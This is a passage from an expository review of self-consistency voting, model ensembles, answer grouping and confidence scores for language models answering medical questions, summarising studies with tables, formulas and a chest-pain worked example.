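Different models have different training, so their errors may overlap less than those of repeated samples from one model. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering* (2025), combined four models with about 13 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, MedLlama and MedAlpaca. Their first method weights each model's vote according to how often the model answered training questions correctly. Their second method groups questions with similar wording and learns separate weights for each group, so a model's vote can count for more on the questions it handles well.

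| Method | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 32.0% | 37.3% |
| Weighted vote | 35.8% | 37.3% |
| Weighted vote with separate weights for each group | 38.0% | 38.1% |

The largest gain, six points on MedMCQA, came from combining models that were all weak, scoring between 26% and 32% where guessing would give 25%. On MedQA, where each question had five options, MedAlpaca scored 37.3% and the other three models scored about 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Models that answer almost at random can add little to a vote with a better model, and the weighted vote scored the same as MedAlpaca alone. On PubMedQA, the best single model scored 95.3% and the second method raised this to 96.4%. These scores are not comparable with those in other studies, because the test used 11,269 questions and experts have labelled only 1,000.

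GPT-4 alone did far better than any of these combinations. In a preliminary test on samples of 200 questions, it scored 71% on MedMCQA and 66.5% on MedQA. The exact figures should be treated with caution, because the same test gave MedAlpaca 70% on MedQA, almost twice its score in the main test. Still, a team that can run one much stronger model would gain more from using it than from combining weak ones. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that combining models may offer little improvement when they share blind spots.

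### A radiology test that counts harmful answers

Unlike the studies above, Wind and colleagues' radiology test, SaFE-Scale, shows whether voting prevents errors that could harm a patient. It used 200 questions and 34 models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. A radiologist labelled 289 of the 865 answer options high-risk. A second radiologist independently labelled the same options and agreed on 59.8% of them, so the labels depend partly on judgement and the exact rates of high-risk error are uncertain.

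Wind and colleagues compared one greedy answer with a vote across sampled answers for eight of the models. Six models gave 20 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, and two expensive models gave five and three.

| Material in the prompt | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, one answer | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
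| Passages from a simple search | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Radiologist's explanation with a distracting sentence added | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Voting changed every figure by less than one point, whereas the search passages alone lowered high-risk errors from 9.4% to 7.4%. Using the passages also requires only one answer from the model, instead of the up to 20 used in voting.

The experiment was a weak test of self-consistency, however, because the prompt limited every model's answer to a single letter. Models without built-in reasoning could write at most ten tokens, too few for a chain of thought, so voting could do little more than reproduce their greedy answers. Only the reasoning models, which could write up to 4,096 tokens, had different chains to vote over. The results show that repeating a short question gains almost nothing, but they are weaker evidence about voting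 over written reasoning, which gained Flan-PaLM seven points.

What the models had to read made a much larger difference. These are the averages for all 34 models without voting:

| Material in the prompt | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| As many retrieved passages as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% |
| Passages from a simple search | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |
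| Radiologist's explanation with a distracting sentence added | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% |

The radiologist's explanation reduced high-risk errors by more than three quarters and improved accuracy in all 34 models. The radiologist knew the right answer and explained, typically in 32 words, why it was correct, leaving out only the option letter. No hospital could supply such a text for a question whose answer isn't yet known, so Wind and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what perfect reference material could achieve. The search results, which are the realistic comparison, removed at most a fifth of the high-risk errors.

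Adding one distracting or partly conflicting sentence to the ideal text raised high-risk errors from 2.6% to 3.5%, even though the sentence did not change the right answer. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

Wind and colleagues also measured how consistently each model repeated its answers, and called this its confidence. If p_a is the share of samples that gave answer a, and the question has n options, the confidence is

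C = 1 − (−Σ_a p_a log p_a) / log(n + 1)

The extra 1 in the denominator allows for samples without a usable answer. Confidence is 100% when all samples agree and falls as they spread out. Without any material, confidence averaged 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. With the radiologist's explanation, it averaged 98.5% and 85.4%. The explanation made high-risk errors rarer, but confidence in the remaining ones was still fairly high.

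The researchers counted an answer as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, potentially harmful and had a confidence of at least 80%. On a four-option question with 20 samples, reaching that confidence requires at least 19 samples to agree. When the models had no material, 8.0% of all answers were dangerously overconfident, compared with 12.0% that were high-risk errors of any kind. Most high-risk errors were therefore ones that a model repeated in almost every sample, so voting cannot remove them.

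The simple search lowered the rate of dangerously overconfident answers to 5.7%. The multi-step search was more accurate but left the rate at 8.0%, and average confidence in its high-risk errors rose to 93.0%. This method condenses its findings into a single report, which the model uses to generate every sample. If the report supports a wrong option, all the samples may give that answer.

Finally, Wind and colleagues took votes among three different models, using one greedy answer from each. Their four groups were more accurate than the average of the 34 models but, on average, slightly less accurate than their own best member. One group consisted of Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1, three of the largest and strongest models in the test. Without any material, this group answered 85.5% of the questions correctly, and on 7.0% all three models chose the same wrong option. With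 passages from the simple search, accuracy rose to 87.0%, but the share of questions with a unanimous error also rose, to 9.0%. More than two thirds of the remaining errors were then unanimous, and a clinician who saw all three models agree would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

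## Combining answers written in free text

When a clinician asks a question without giving options, the sampled answers are phrases or paragraphs, and the software has to identify which agree before it can count votes.

Suppose a 58-year-old man has sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back, and five samples from a model name these diagnoses:

1. Heart attack
2. Myocardial infarction
3. STEMI
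4. NSTEMI
5. Aortic dissection

A program that compares the text finds five different answers with one vote each. But the first two both mean heart attack, and STEMI and NSTEMI are types of heart attack. Doctors try to reopen the blocked artery at once in a STEMI, while an NSTEMI often allows them a day or more. The fifth answer, aortic dissection, is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and the blood thinners that doctors give for a heart attack can make it fatal. Heart attack wins by four votes to one if all its types count together, or with two votes out of five if they don't. Aortic dissection loses under both counts, although the possibility of it should make a doctor hesitate before giving blood thinners.

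### How much the answers vary

Even at a low temperature, a model can word its answer differently each time. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, asked five small models 100 consumer health questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and question set, 76–99% of the answers were unique, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The most common wording accounted for only 11–26% of the runs (10% would mean that all ten answers differed), so a vote on exact wording would have been close to a random choice.

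Most of this variation seems to have been paraphrase. Buskila also compared the runs with BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning and scores identical texts as 1. The averages were 0.94–0.97. When asked about afibrinogenaemia, a rare bleeding disorder, Gemma 3 4B gave ten differently worded answers with nearly the same content. One added that the disorder often appears in infancy, and another mentioned joints and muscles.

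These similarity scores are less reassuring than they look because BERTScore rarely gives low values. It scored the models' answers at 0.84–0.85 against the reference answers, even for a model whose answers a separate judging model rated only 0.45 out of 1 for correctness and safety. A score of 0.95 is therefore possible even when a drug or dose has changed.

Answers can also differ in meaning between runs. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a test that ran two diagnosis queries 500 times for each model and set-up, then sorted the answers into clinical categories. Some set-ups still produced a wide spread of diagnoses, while others kept repeating the same wrong one.

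### Matching answers to a fixed list

If a standard list of possible answers exists, software can translate each sample into an entry on the list and count the entries. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did this for diagnoses that five models and more than 3,600 physicians gave for 2,133 written cases. They used SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that gives each concept a code and a set of synonyms. The procedure has three steps:

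1. Standardise the wording, for example by removing filler words and turning plurals into singulars.
2. Look for a concept with a synonym that contains exactly the same words. This matched 78% of the models' diagnoses.
3. Turn each remaining diagnosis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and choose the concept with the most similar embedding. This matched "Chlamydia infection" to "Chlamydial infection".

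The procedure reduced 63,732 different phrases to 18,130 concepts. To check the embeddings, Zöller and colleagues applied them to diagnoses that already had an exact match, and the embeddings chose the same code as the exact match 99.4% of the time. But those were the easy cases, so the check is weak evidence about diagnoses without an exact match. The embedding step also returns a code even when nothing in the vocabulary fits.

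Coding a free-text answer by its diagnosis discards the rest of the answer. If one sample reads "heart attack, but exclude aortic dissection before giving blood thinners", it may be counted only as a vote for heart attack, without the warning.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Without a suitable list, software can compare the answers with each other. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same group if a language model judges that each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. "STEMI" entails "heart attack", but "heart attack" does not entail "STEMI", so they go in separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues use the groups to measure uncertainty, but software can also use them for voting, by returning an answer from the largest group.

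How finely answers should be grouped depends on the question. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes named the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes as KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Those answers belong in separate groups even though they differ by only one letter. In another case, their method put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups, although the exact day was probably irrelevant.

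Written instructions can still leave it unclear which answers to combine. *Calibrated?* (2026) prompts GPT-5-mini to join medical answers with the same drug class, but also to separate answers with different drugs. These rules conflict on the potassium question, because spironolactone (the right answer) and furosemide are different drugs but both diuretics. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) uses a numerical cut-off, joining two diagnoses if the probability of entailment is at least 70% in both directions. A higher cut-off would split more synonyms, and a lower one would merge more distinct diseases.

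Two tests on clinical questions found no general benefit from voting over such groups. In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write ten short answers to each of more than 1,600 questions from British specialist examinations in obstetrics and gynaecology. Specialists checked 105 of the questions and found the grouping entirely correct for only 30%, although a single misplaced answer was enough to make a question's grouping count as incorrect. Across the full set, the answer from the largest group was right 50% of the time, compared with 51% for the answer whose wording had the highest probability under GPT-4o. The researchers counted ties between groups as wrong, which may have slightly lowered the vote's accuracy.

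Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, found that voting produced worse diagnoses than a single answer for seven of eight models. They sampled ten answers for each of 1,000 intensive-care cases with heart conditions, merged diagnoses with similar embeddings and ranked the groups by votes. They scored the top three diagnoses with F1, which rewards correct diagnoses and penalises wrong ones. Voting lowered the score of Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, from 51.3 to 46.8. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, improved, from 37.0 to 39.3.

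Poor merging of synonyms may be part of the reason. The vote merged diagnoses only if their similarity was at least 0.85. When Tamo and colleagues checked embeddings for another purpose, even a looser threshold of 0.80 identified only 58% of the pairs that a judging model had labelled equivalent. Synonyms that aren't merged split the vote and can take up more than one of the top three places.

People can correct the groups. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, GPT-4o merged the diagnoses from five repeated lists per patient, and two physicians then checked for wrong merges. This is practical in a study, but in a clinic it would give the clinician more to read instead of less.

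### Having the model choose a response

In universal self-consistency, the model itself compares the responses. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, sampled eight responses, put them all into a new prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. This can work when responses agree only in part. In one example, each response was a different list of names, and the model picked the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

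Universal self-consistency did almost as well as an ordinary vote on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where such a vote is possible. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with universal self-consistency, 90.4% with a vote and 85.7% with greedy decoding. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and are answered in free text, universal self-consistency raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chen and colleagues did not test medical questions.

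More samples do not always help, because the model has to read and compare them all at once. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues used 16 responses instead of eight, which they attribute to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting. The most consistent response also may not be the most useful. When they asked the model to choose the most detailed summary of a long document instead of the most consistent one, the chosen summaries were closer to summaries written by people.

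The method returns one response and discards the others. For the man with chest pain, it would probably return a response about a heart attack, with no vote count to show that another sample had named aortic dissection. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) proposes building the answer from segments that several responses share, which could preserve a useful detail from a response that would otherwise be discarded. A warning that appears in only one sample would still tend to be left out.

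### Writing a new answer from the samples

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes ensemble refinement, which Google used with Med-PaLM 2, the successor to its Flan-PaLM-based medical model. The model first writes 11 chains of thought with answers. It then receives the question again with all 11 and writes a refined explanation and answer. It repeats this second stage 33 times, and the most frequent answer becomes the final one.

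| Question set | Direct answer after worked examples | Vote over 11 chains | Ensemble refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| MedMCQA | 71.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| PubMedQA | 79.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Professional medicine (272 questions) | 95.2% | 93.4% | 92.3% |

Refinement scored 1.7 points higher than the vote on MedQA, or about 22 questions, but used four times as many outputs. The comparison doesn't include a plain vote over 44 chains, so some of the gain could come from the extra sampling. On PubMedQA, both methods did worse than direct answers, as voting had with Flan-PaLM. The prompt may have been the cause, because a single response scored 79.8% with a different prompt, and a vote over 11 scored 81.8%.

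All these results come from multiple-choice questions. Refinement could also produce long answers, since the model writes new text in the second stage, but the researchers did not try this because of the resources it would require. Physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's long answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria, but the model wrote each of those answers in a single run at a temperature of zero.

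A refined answer can keep a warning that appears in only one sample if the argument for it is persuasive. It can also omit the warning or add a claim that appears in no sample, and a reader who sees only the final text cannot tell. All 33 second-stage outputs draw on the same 11 chains, so a persuasive mistake in one chain can influence every output.

### Resolving samples that disagree

A group at Drexel University developed a variant called ensemble reasoning that needs less computation. They object that a plain vote settles the answer but leaves the reasoning inconsistent. If six of ten samples give one cancer stage and four give another, the clinician gets the majority stage, but the rationales still contradict each other. Even samples that agree on the stage may give incompatible reasons for it.

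Chang, Lucas and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, tested the method on breast cancer pathology reports, using the medical model Med42-70B. The model had to find the T stage, which describes the tumour's size and extent, or the N stage, which describes its spread to lymph nodes. Each has four possible values, so the software could count the answers directly. The model answered ten times per report, giving a rationale each time. If all ten answers agreed, the software accepted that answer. Otherwise, it grouped the rationales by answer and presented them to the model as the opinions of an expert panel, warning that the majority might be wrong. The model then answered ten more times, and the software chose the most frequent answer.

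| Measure | T stage, 1,031 reports | N stage, 800 reports |
|---|---|---|
| F1, one chain of thought | 0.790 | 0.825 |
| F1, vote over ten | 0.793 | 0.825 |
| F1, ensemble reasoning | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| Disagreement between samples (entropy), vote | 0.162 | 0.093 |
| Disagreement between samples (entropy), ensemble reasoning | 0.036 | 0.023 |

Disagreement fell by about three quarters, but F1, averaged over the stages, rose by only about 0.01. All ten new answers follow from the same set of arguments, so one would expect them to agree more whether or not those arguments are right. Some reports did move from a wrong majority to ten correct answers. But the method cannot correct reports that start with ten identical wrong answers, because they never reach the second round.

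The gains on examination questions were larger, at least for weaker models. *Reasoning with large language models for medical question answering* (Lucas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared ensemble reasoning with a vote over chains of thought on sample questions from the three steps of the US licensing examination. With ensemble reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3.4, 4.0 and 2.5 points higher than with the vote on Steps 1, 2 and 3, and Med42-70B scored 2.3, 5.0 and 4.2 points higher. Results for GPT-4 Turbo were mixed, with a gain of 1.15 points on Step 1. All three models' Step 1 gains are multiples of about 1.15, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo got one more question right on that step.

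### Keeping more than one diagnosis

A minority diagnosis has a better chance of surviving if each sample is a ranked list and the software combines the lists. Zöller and colleagues gave each diagnosis d the score

S(d) = Σ_i w_i / r_i(d)

where r_i(d) is its rank on list i and w_i is a weight based on the accuracy of the model or physicians behind that list. Diagnoses missing from a list get nothing from it. Suppose that four samples rank heart attack first and aortic dissection second, that a fifth reverses them, and that all weights are 1. Heart attack scores 4 + ½ = 4.5 and aortic dissection scores 4 × ½ + 1 = 3, so the clinician sees both. A rare disease that one sample ranks third scores only ⅓ and could still fall off a short list.

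In a study by Zöller and colleagues, combining lists of diagnoses from five different models helped more with suggesting possibilities than with choosing between them. The right diagnosis was in the top five of the combined list more often than for any single model, but it was in first place only about as often as for the best model.

Individual models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34–54% of cases. An individual physician had listed it in 30–38% of those cases, and the models' wrong first choices matched each other more often than they matched the physicians'.

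## Using agreement between samples as a measure of confidence

The share of samples that give the winning answer in a vote can serve as a confidence score. If 18 of 20 samples name spironolactone, the agreement rate is 90%. Software can return the answer when the agreement rate reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise abstain, which means withholding the answer and passing the question to a clinician. Abstention can stop some of the guesses that a vote would let through, but not shared errors, because the samples agree on them.

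### A worked example

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with 20 samples each, with these invented results:

| Samples that agree | Average agreement | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 16–19 | 88% | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| 12–15 | 68% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Fewer than 12 | 45% | 15 | 5 | 10 |

A higher threshold means fewer errors but also fewer answers:

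| Threshold | Questions answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0 |
| 12 of 20 | 85 | 14 | 16% | 5 |
| 16 of 20 | 65 | 6 | 9% | 17 |
| 20 of 20 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 38 |

With a threshold of 16, the error rate falls from 24% to 9%, but a clinician has to handle 35 questions, including 17 that the model had answered correctly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are and how much time the clinician has. Two errors remain even at the strictest threshold.

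The same threshold can fail badly on a single question. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, as with spironolactone in the potassium example, at least 16 of 20 samples will name it only about 5% of the time, so the software nearly always withholds it. A wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time will pass the threshold 99.7% of the time.

### Judging a confidence score

The error rate among the questions a system chooses to answer is its selective risk, and the share of questions it answers is its coverage. If c_i is the confidence for question i, t is the threshold and N is the number of questions, then

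coverage(t) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[c_i ≥ t]

risk(t) = Σ_i 1[c_i ≥ t and answer i is wrong] / Σ_i 1[c_i ≥ t]

At a threshold of 16 in the example, coverage is 65% and selective risk is 9%.

Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With the four rows of the first table as scores, the AUROC is 0.82.

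Calibration is the match between confidence and the frequency of correct answers. In the second row of that table, average agreement is 88% but 84% of the answers are right, so the score is slightly overconfident. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across the rows, weighted by the number of questions in each. In the example it is about 6 percentage points, or 0.06.

A score can be good by one of these measures and poor by the other. If the software assigned 76% confidence to every answer in the example, calibration would be perfect, because 76 of the 100 answers are right. But the AUROC would be 0.5, and no threshold would separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

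### Semantic entropy

Once software has grouped free-text answers by meaning, semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. If p_c is the share of samples in group c,

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The entropy is 0 when all samples have the same meaning. Unlike the agreement rate, it also depends on how the other samples are divided among alternatives. If 12 of 20 samples agree, the entropy (using natural logarithms) is 0.67 when the other eight all give one alternative and 1.23 when they are divided evenly among four.

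The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. For the five diagnoses of the man with chest pain, H is 1.33 if STEMI and NSTEMI each form their own group and 0.50 if all types of heart attack are grouped together. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer under the first grouping and return it under the second.

### From Flan-PaLM to later models

Google's researchers tested abstention with Flan-PaLM in 2022. They sampled 41 chains of thought for each MedQA question and withheld the answers with the least agreement. When they withheld 45% of the answers, accuracy on the rest was 82.5%, compared with 67.6% when the model answered every question using a vote over 11 chains. If the vote over 41 chains had about the same overall accuracy, roughly half of the withheld answers were right. The researchers called the analysis preliminary. Current models score higher on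 MedQA while answering every question, so the experiment is mainly useful as early evidence that agreement between samples is somewhat related to correctness.

Agreement between samples can be a weaker sign of correctness in a larger model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of the results, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's, at 52% compared with 48%.

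Ding suggests that training after the initial stage may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this. Shuffling the answer options showed that part of the agreement between samples came from position bias, the tendency to favor options because of where they appear in the list.

Tests of models on medical problems have found similar overconfidence. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, agreement between samples overstated the accuracy of o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models of the time, and that of smaller models even more. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, models were also highly consistent when they made potentially harmful errors.

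### Agreement compared with stated confidence

A cheaper way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, usually as a number from 0 to 100. This can work with a single sample. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement in three open models that reason at length before answering. They also tested a combined score, which is the average of the agreement rate and the mean stated confidence of the samples that gave the winning answer. These are the AUROC values for 818 health questions:

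| Samples | Agreement | Stated confidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.699 | – |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.695 | 0.738 | 0.774 |
| 8 | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.779 |

Agreement became a better measure of confidence as samples were added but never matched stated confidence. This is partly because two samples can only agree fully or not at all. Del and colleagues also note that a reasoning model may consider and reject several answers within one chain, so a single sample may already reflect doubt that would otherwise appear only as differences between samples. The combined score did better with two samples than either score alone did with eight. Most other subjects showed the same pattern, although agreement did better than stated confidence on law questions.

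Comparisons of confidence scores on medical tasks have given mixed results. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested 27 scores with Llama-3.1 and 11 of them with GPT-4.1, asking the models to name a diagnosis without a list of options. Scores based on agreement were best at separating right from wrong diagnoses on MedQA cases, but stated confidence did better on DDXPlus (synthetic patients) and MediTOD (doctor-patient dialogues).

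The researchers also revealed each case in six stages, from one line to the full record, to see whether confidence rose along with accuracy. Across the stages, GPT-4.1's accuracy on DDXPlus had a correlation of 0.99 with its stated confidence and 0.11 with the agreement rate. These correlations are rough because there were only six stages.

Ren and colleagues suggest that common diseases distort agreement between samples. If a patient reports only a fever, the cause could be flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model that has seen flu most often in training may answer "flu" in nearly every sample. The agreement then reflects the model's tendency to write "flu" rather than how far the symptoms narrow down the cause. Their method, MedConf, retrieves the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and has the model check which ones the patient has reported, denied or not mentioned. In their example,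 a patient has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model proposes appendicitis. MedConf gives this diagnosis a confidence of only 30 out of 100 because other decisive symptoms are missing.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models with seven or eight billion parameters on questions about medical images. Confidence scores based on agreement between samples were better calibrated than those stated in the models' output, but took more computation.

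Stated confidence can also be unreliable in stronger models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline that answers at random and reports its confidence accurately. Most of this evidence favours checking both agreement between samples and stated confidence on questions like those a system will face, and combining the two where possible.

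### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often all the samples repeat the same wrong answer and developed a method, ProbeGuard, to detect such errors. (They are not the group that introduced self-consistency.) They used an existing system that samples eight answers with rationales from Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with eight billion parameters. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed point, adds it to the prompt and samples eight new answers. It stops when all eight agree or after eight rounds.

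On MedQA, all eight samples agreed in the first round on 746 questions (59% of the set), and the unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On MedMCQA, 22.3% of the unanimous first-round answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, the harder set of specialist questions, the samples still agreed in the first round on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong.

ProbeGuard uses the record of how the samples came to agree, such as how many rounds they took and whether a minority answer persisted. The error rate was higher when agreement took longer, rising from 13.4% for immediate agreement to 58.2% for agreement in round four. On all MedQA questions, a score based on the record had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.512 for agreement in the final round.

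That comparison overstates ProbeGuard's advantage. The system keeps sampling until its answers agree, so final agreement is 100% for every question it settles and can hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. First-round agreement, which ordinary self-consistency would report, had an AUROC of 0.677, so the record of later rounds added only about 0.02. Stated confidence scored 0.585, well below first-round agreement, which is the reverse of what Del and colleagues found.

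### Two checks on a unanimous vote

When the samples agree immediately, there are no later rounds to examine, so ProbeGuard checks whether the rationales behind the answers support one another and whether the vote stays the same given evidence against it.

The idea behind the rationale check is that a model with the relevant knowledge should give the same reason each time, while a model repeating a mistake may invent a different justification in each sample. The software extracts the concluding claim from each of the eight rationales. A smaller language model then estimates the probability e_ij that claim i entails claim j. The score is the average, over all 28 pairs, of the lower of the two probabilities:

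S = mean_{i<j} min(e_ij, e_ji)

The researchers call this score rationale semantic entropy, although a high value means the claims agree. Its AUROC on the unanimous MedQA votes was only 0.587. One of their cases suggests why. A patient who had been in hospital for a week after a stroke developed pneumonia, and all eight samples gave *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause. Every rationale treated the infection as caught outside hospital, so the reasons agreed but were all wrong.

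The counter-evidence check caught this error. The model writes two to four search queries meant to challenge the unanimous answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers eight more times with the documents in the prompt and instructions to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. For the stroke patient, the queries were about hospital-acquired pneumonia, and all eight new answers changed to the correct one, *Staphylococcus aureus*.

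Models often abandon an answer simply because someone questions it, so Wang and colleagues tested the instruction and the documents separately on the 746 unanimous votes:

| What the model received | Wrong votes that changed | Right votes that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge with counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge without documents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Challenge with unrelated documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
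| Neutral instruction with counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The content of the documents clearly caused most of the changes. Right votes were far more numerous than wrong ones, so the 4.2% of right votes that changed comes to about 27, compared with 14 wrong votes that changed. A change of answer is therefore a reason for caution but does not prove an error. Of the 100 wrong votes, 86 stayed the same when challenged.

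ProbeGuard combines the rationale score with the share of new answers that keep the original choice. On unanimous votes, this combination had an AUROC of 0.685. The average log-probability of the tokens in the model's output, which takes much less computation, reached 0.680 on the same votes, and adding it to the two checks gave 0.730. The counter-evidence check typically took 114 seconds per question, on top of the 72 seconds the system needed to answer.

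### What the statistical guarantee covers

ProbeGuard returns a unanimous answer only if its combined score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the user chooses a maximum selective risk α, and the software tries 20 candidates on a calibration set, which consists of questions with known answers. If a candidate lets through n questions with E errors, the software calculates

p = P[Bin(n, α) ≤ E]

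This is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were α. A candidate passes if p is at most 0.00125, which is 5% divided by the 40 tests that ProbeGuard runs (20 thresholds for each of two groups of questions). With α at 15%, a candidate that lets through no errors at all still needs at least 42 questions to pass. With α at 5%, it needs 131. The software then chooses the passing candidate that answers the most questions. The guarantee is that

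P[selective risk ≤ α] ≥ 95%

where the 95% refers to the random choice of calibration questions.

With the error limit α set at 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions, or about 32% of all the MedQA questions. Of the answers it gave, 9.0% were wrong. Both results are averages over 50 random splits of the data. The unanimous answers already met the 15% limit without ProbeGuard, since only 13.4% of them were wrong, so the benefit is the drop from 13.4% to 9.0%. These figures imply that about four in five of the withheld answers were right.

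More calibration data helped considerably. With 875 extra questions, ProbeGuard could answer 89.2% of the unanimous questions under the 15% error limit. It could also meet a 10% limit for the first time, answering 21.9% of the unanimous questions with an observed error rate of 6.5%.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the later questions are independent draws from the same distribution. A hospital would therefore need its own set of cases with known answers, and would have to recalibrate if its mix of patients changed. The guarantee also applies to the questions as a whole, not to each specialty. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the returned answers were wrong, although this figure comes from only 42 unanimous questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar way to set a threshold for any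 confidence score. It also needs calibration data, and with plain agreement as the score it could not distinguish between unanimous votes, which all score the same.

The study used only multiple-choice questions and models with eight billion parameters. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model of the same size, was wrong in only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA votes, so how often unanimous votes are wrong depends strongly on the model.

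### Checking claims with several agents

Another approach is to give the same model several roles and test the claims it makes in each. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, Martinez (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B to answer as four specialists. For each specialist's explanation, the model wrote four questions about its factual claims and answered them twice, once with the explanation and once without it. The software multiplied each specialist's stated confidence by the share of consistent answers, then used the results to weight the specialists' votes.

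On 250 MedQA questions chosen because the specialists disagreed, calibration error fell from 0.355 for a single specialist to 0.091 for the full system. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 59.2%, but AUROC rose only from 0.574 to 0.630. Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from lowering confidence overall, from an average of 90% to 57%, which is close to the actual accuracy. A confidence threshold would still separate right from wrong answers poorly. The full system also took about seven times as long as a single specialist.

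### Letting the model choose to abstain

Software can offer the model an option such as "I don't know" instead of applying a threshold. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* with MedQA and AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. They also made versions of each question without the most important fact, such as a decisive symptom or test result.

Human reviewers examined 49 of these incomplete questions and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. Models from the Qwen family abstained on five of those 38 (13.2% recall) and on two of the other 11. The models were therefore usually right when they abstained (71.4% precision), but they failed to abstain on most of the questions that called for it.

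The four GPT models in the study never abstained on AMBOSS. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4.1 was right on 82.4% of the complete questions and 65.4% of the incomplete ones that offered the option to abstain, so it often gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it told the models that one of the options was correct and asked them to select it. When Machcha and colleagues turned on the Qwen models' built-in reasoning, the models abstained slightly less often.

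## How explanations are produced, and how accurate they are

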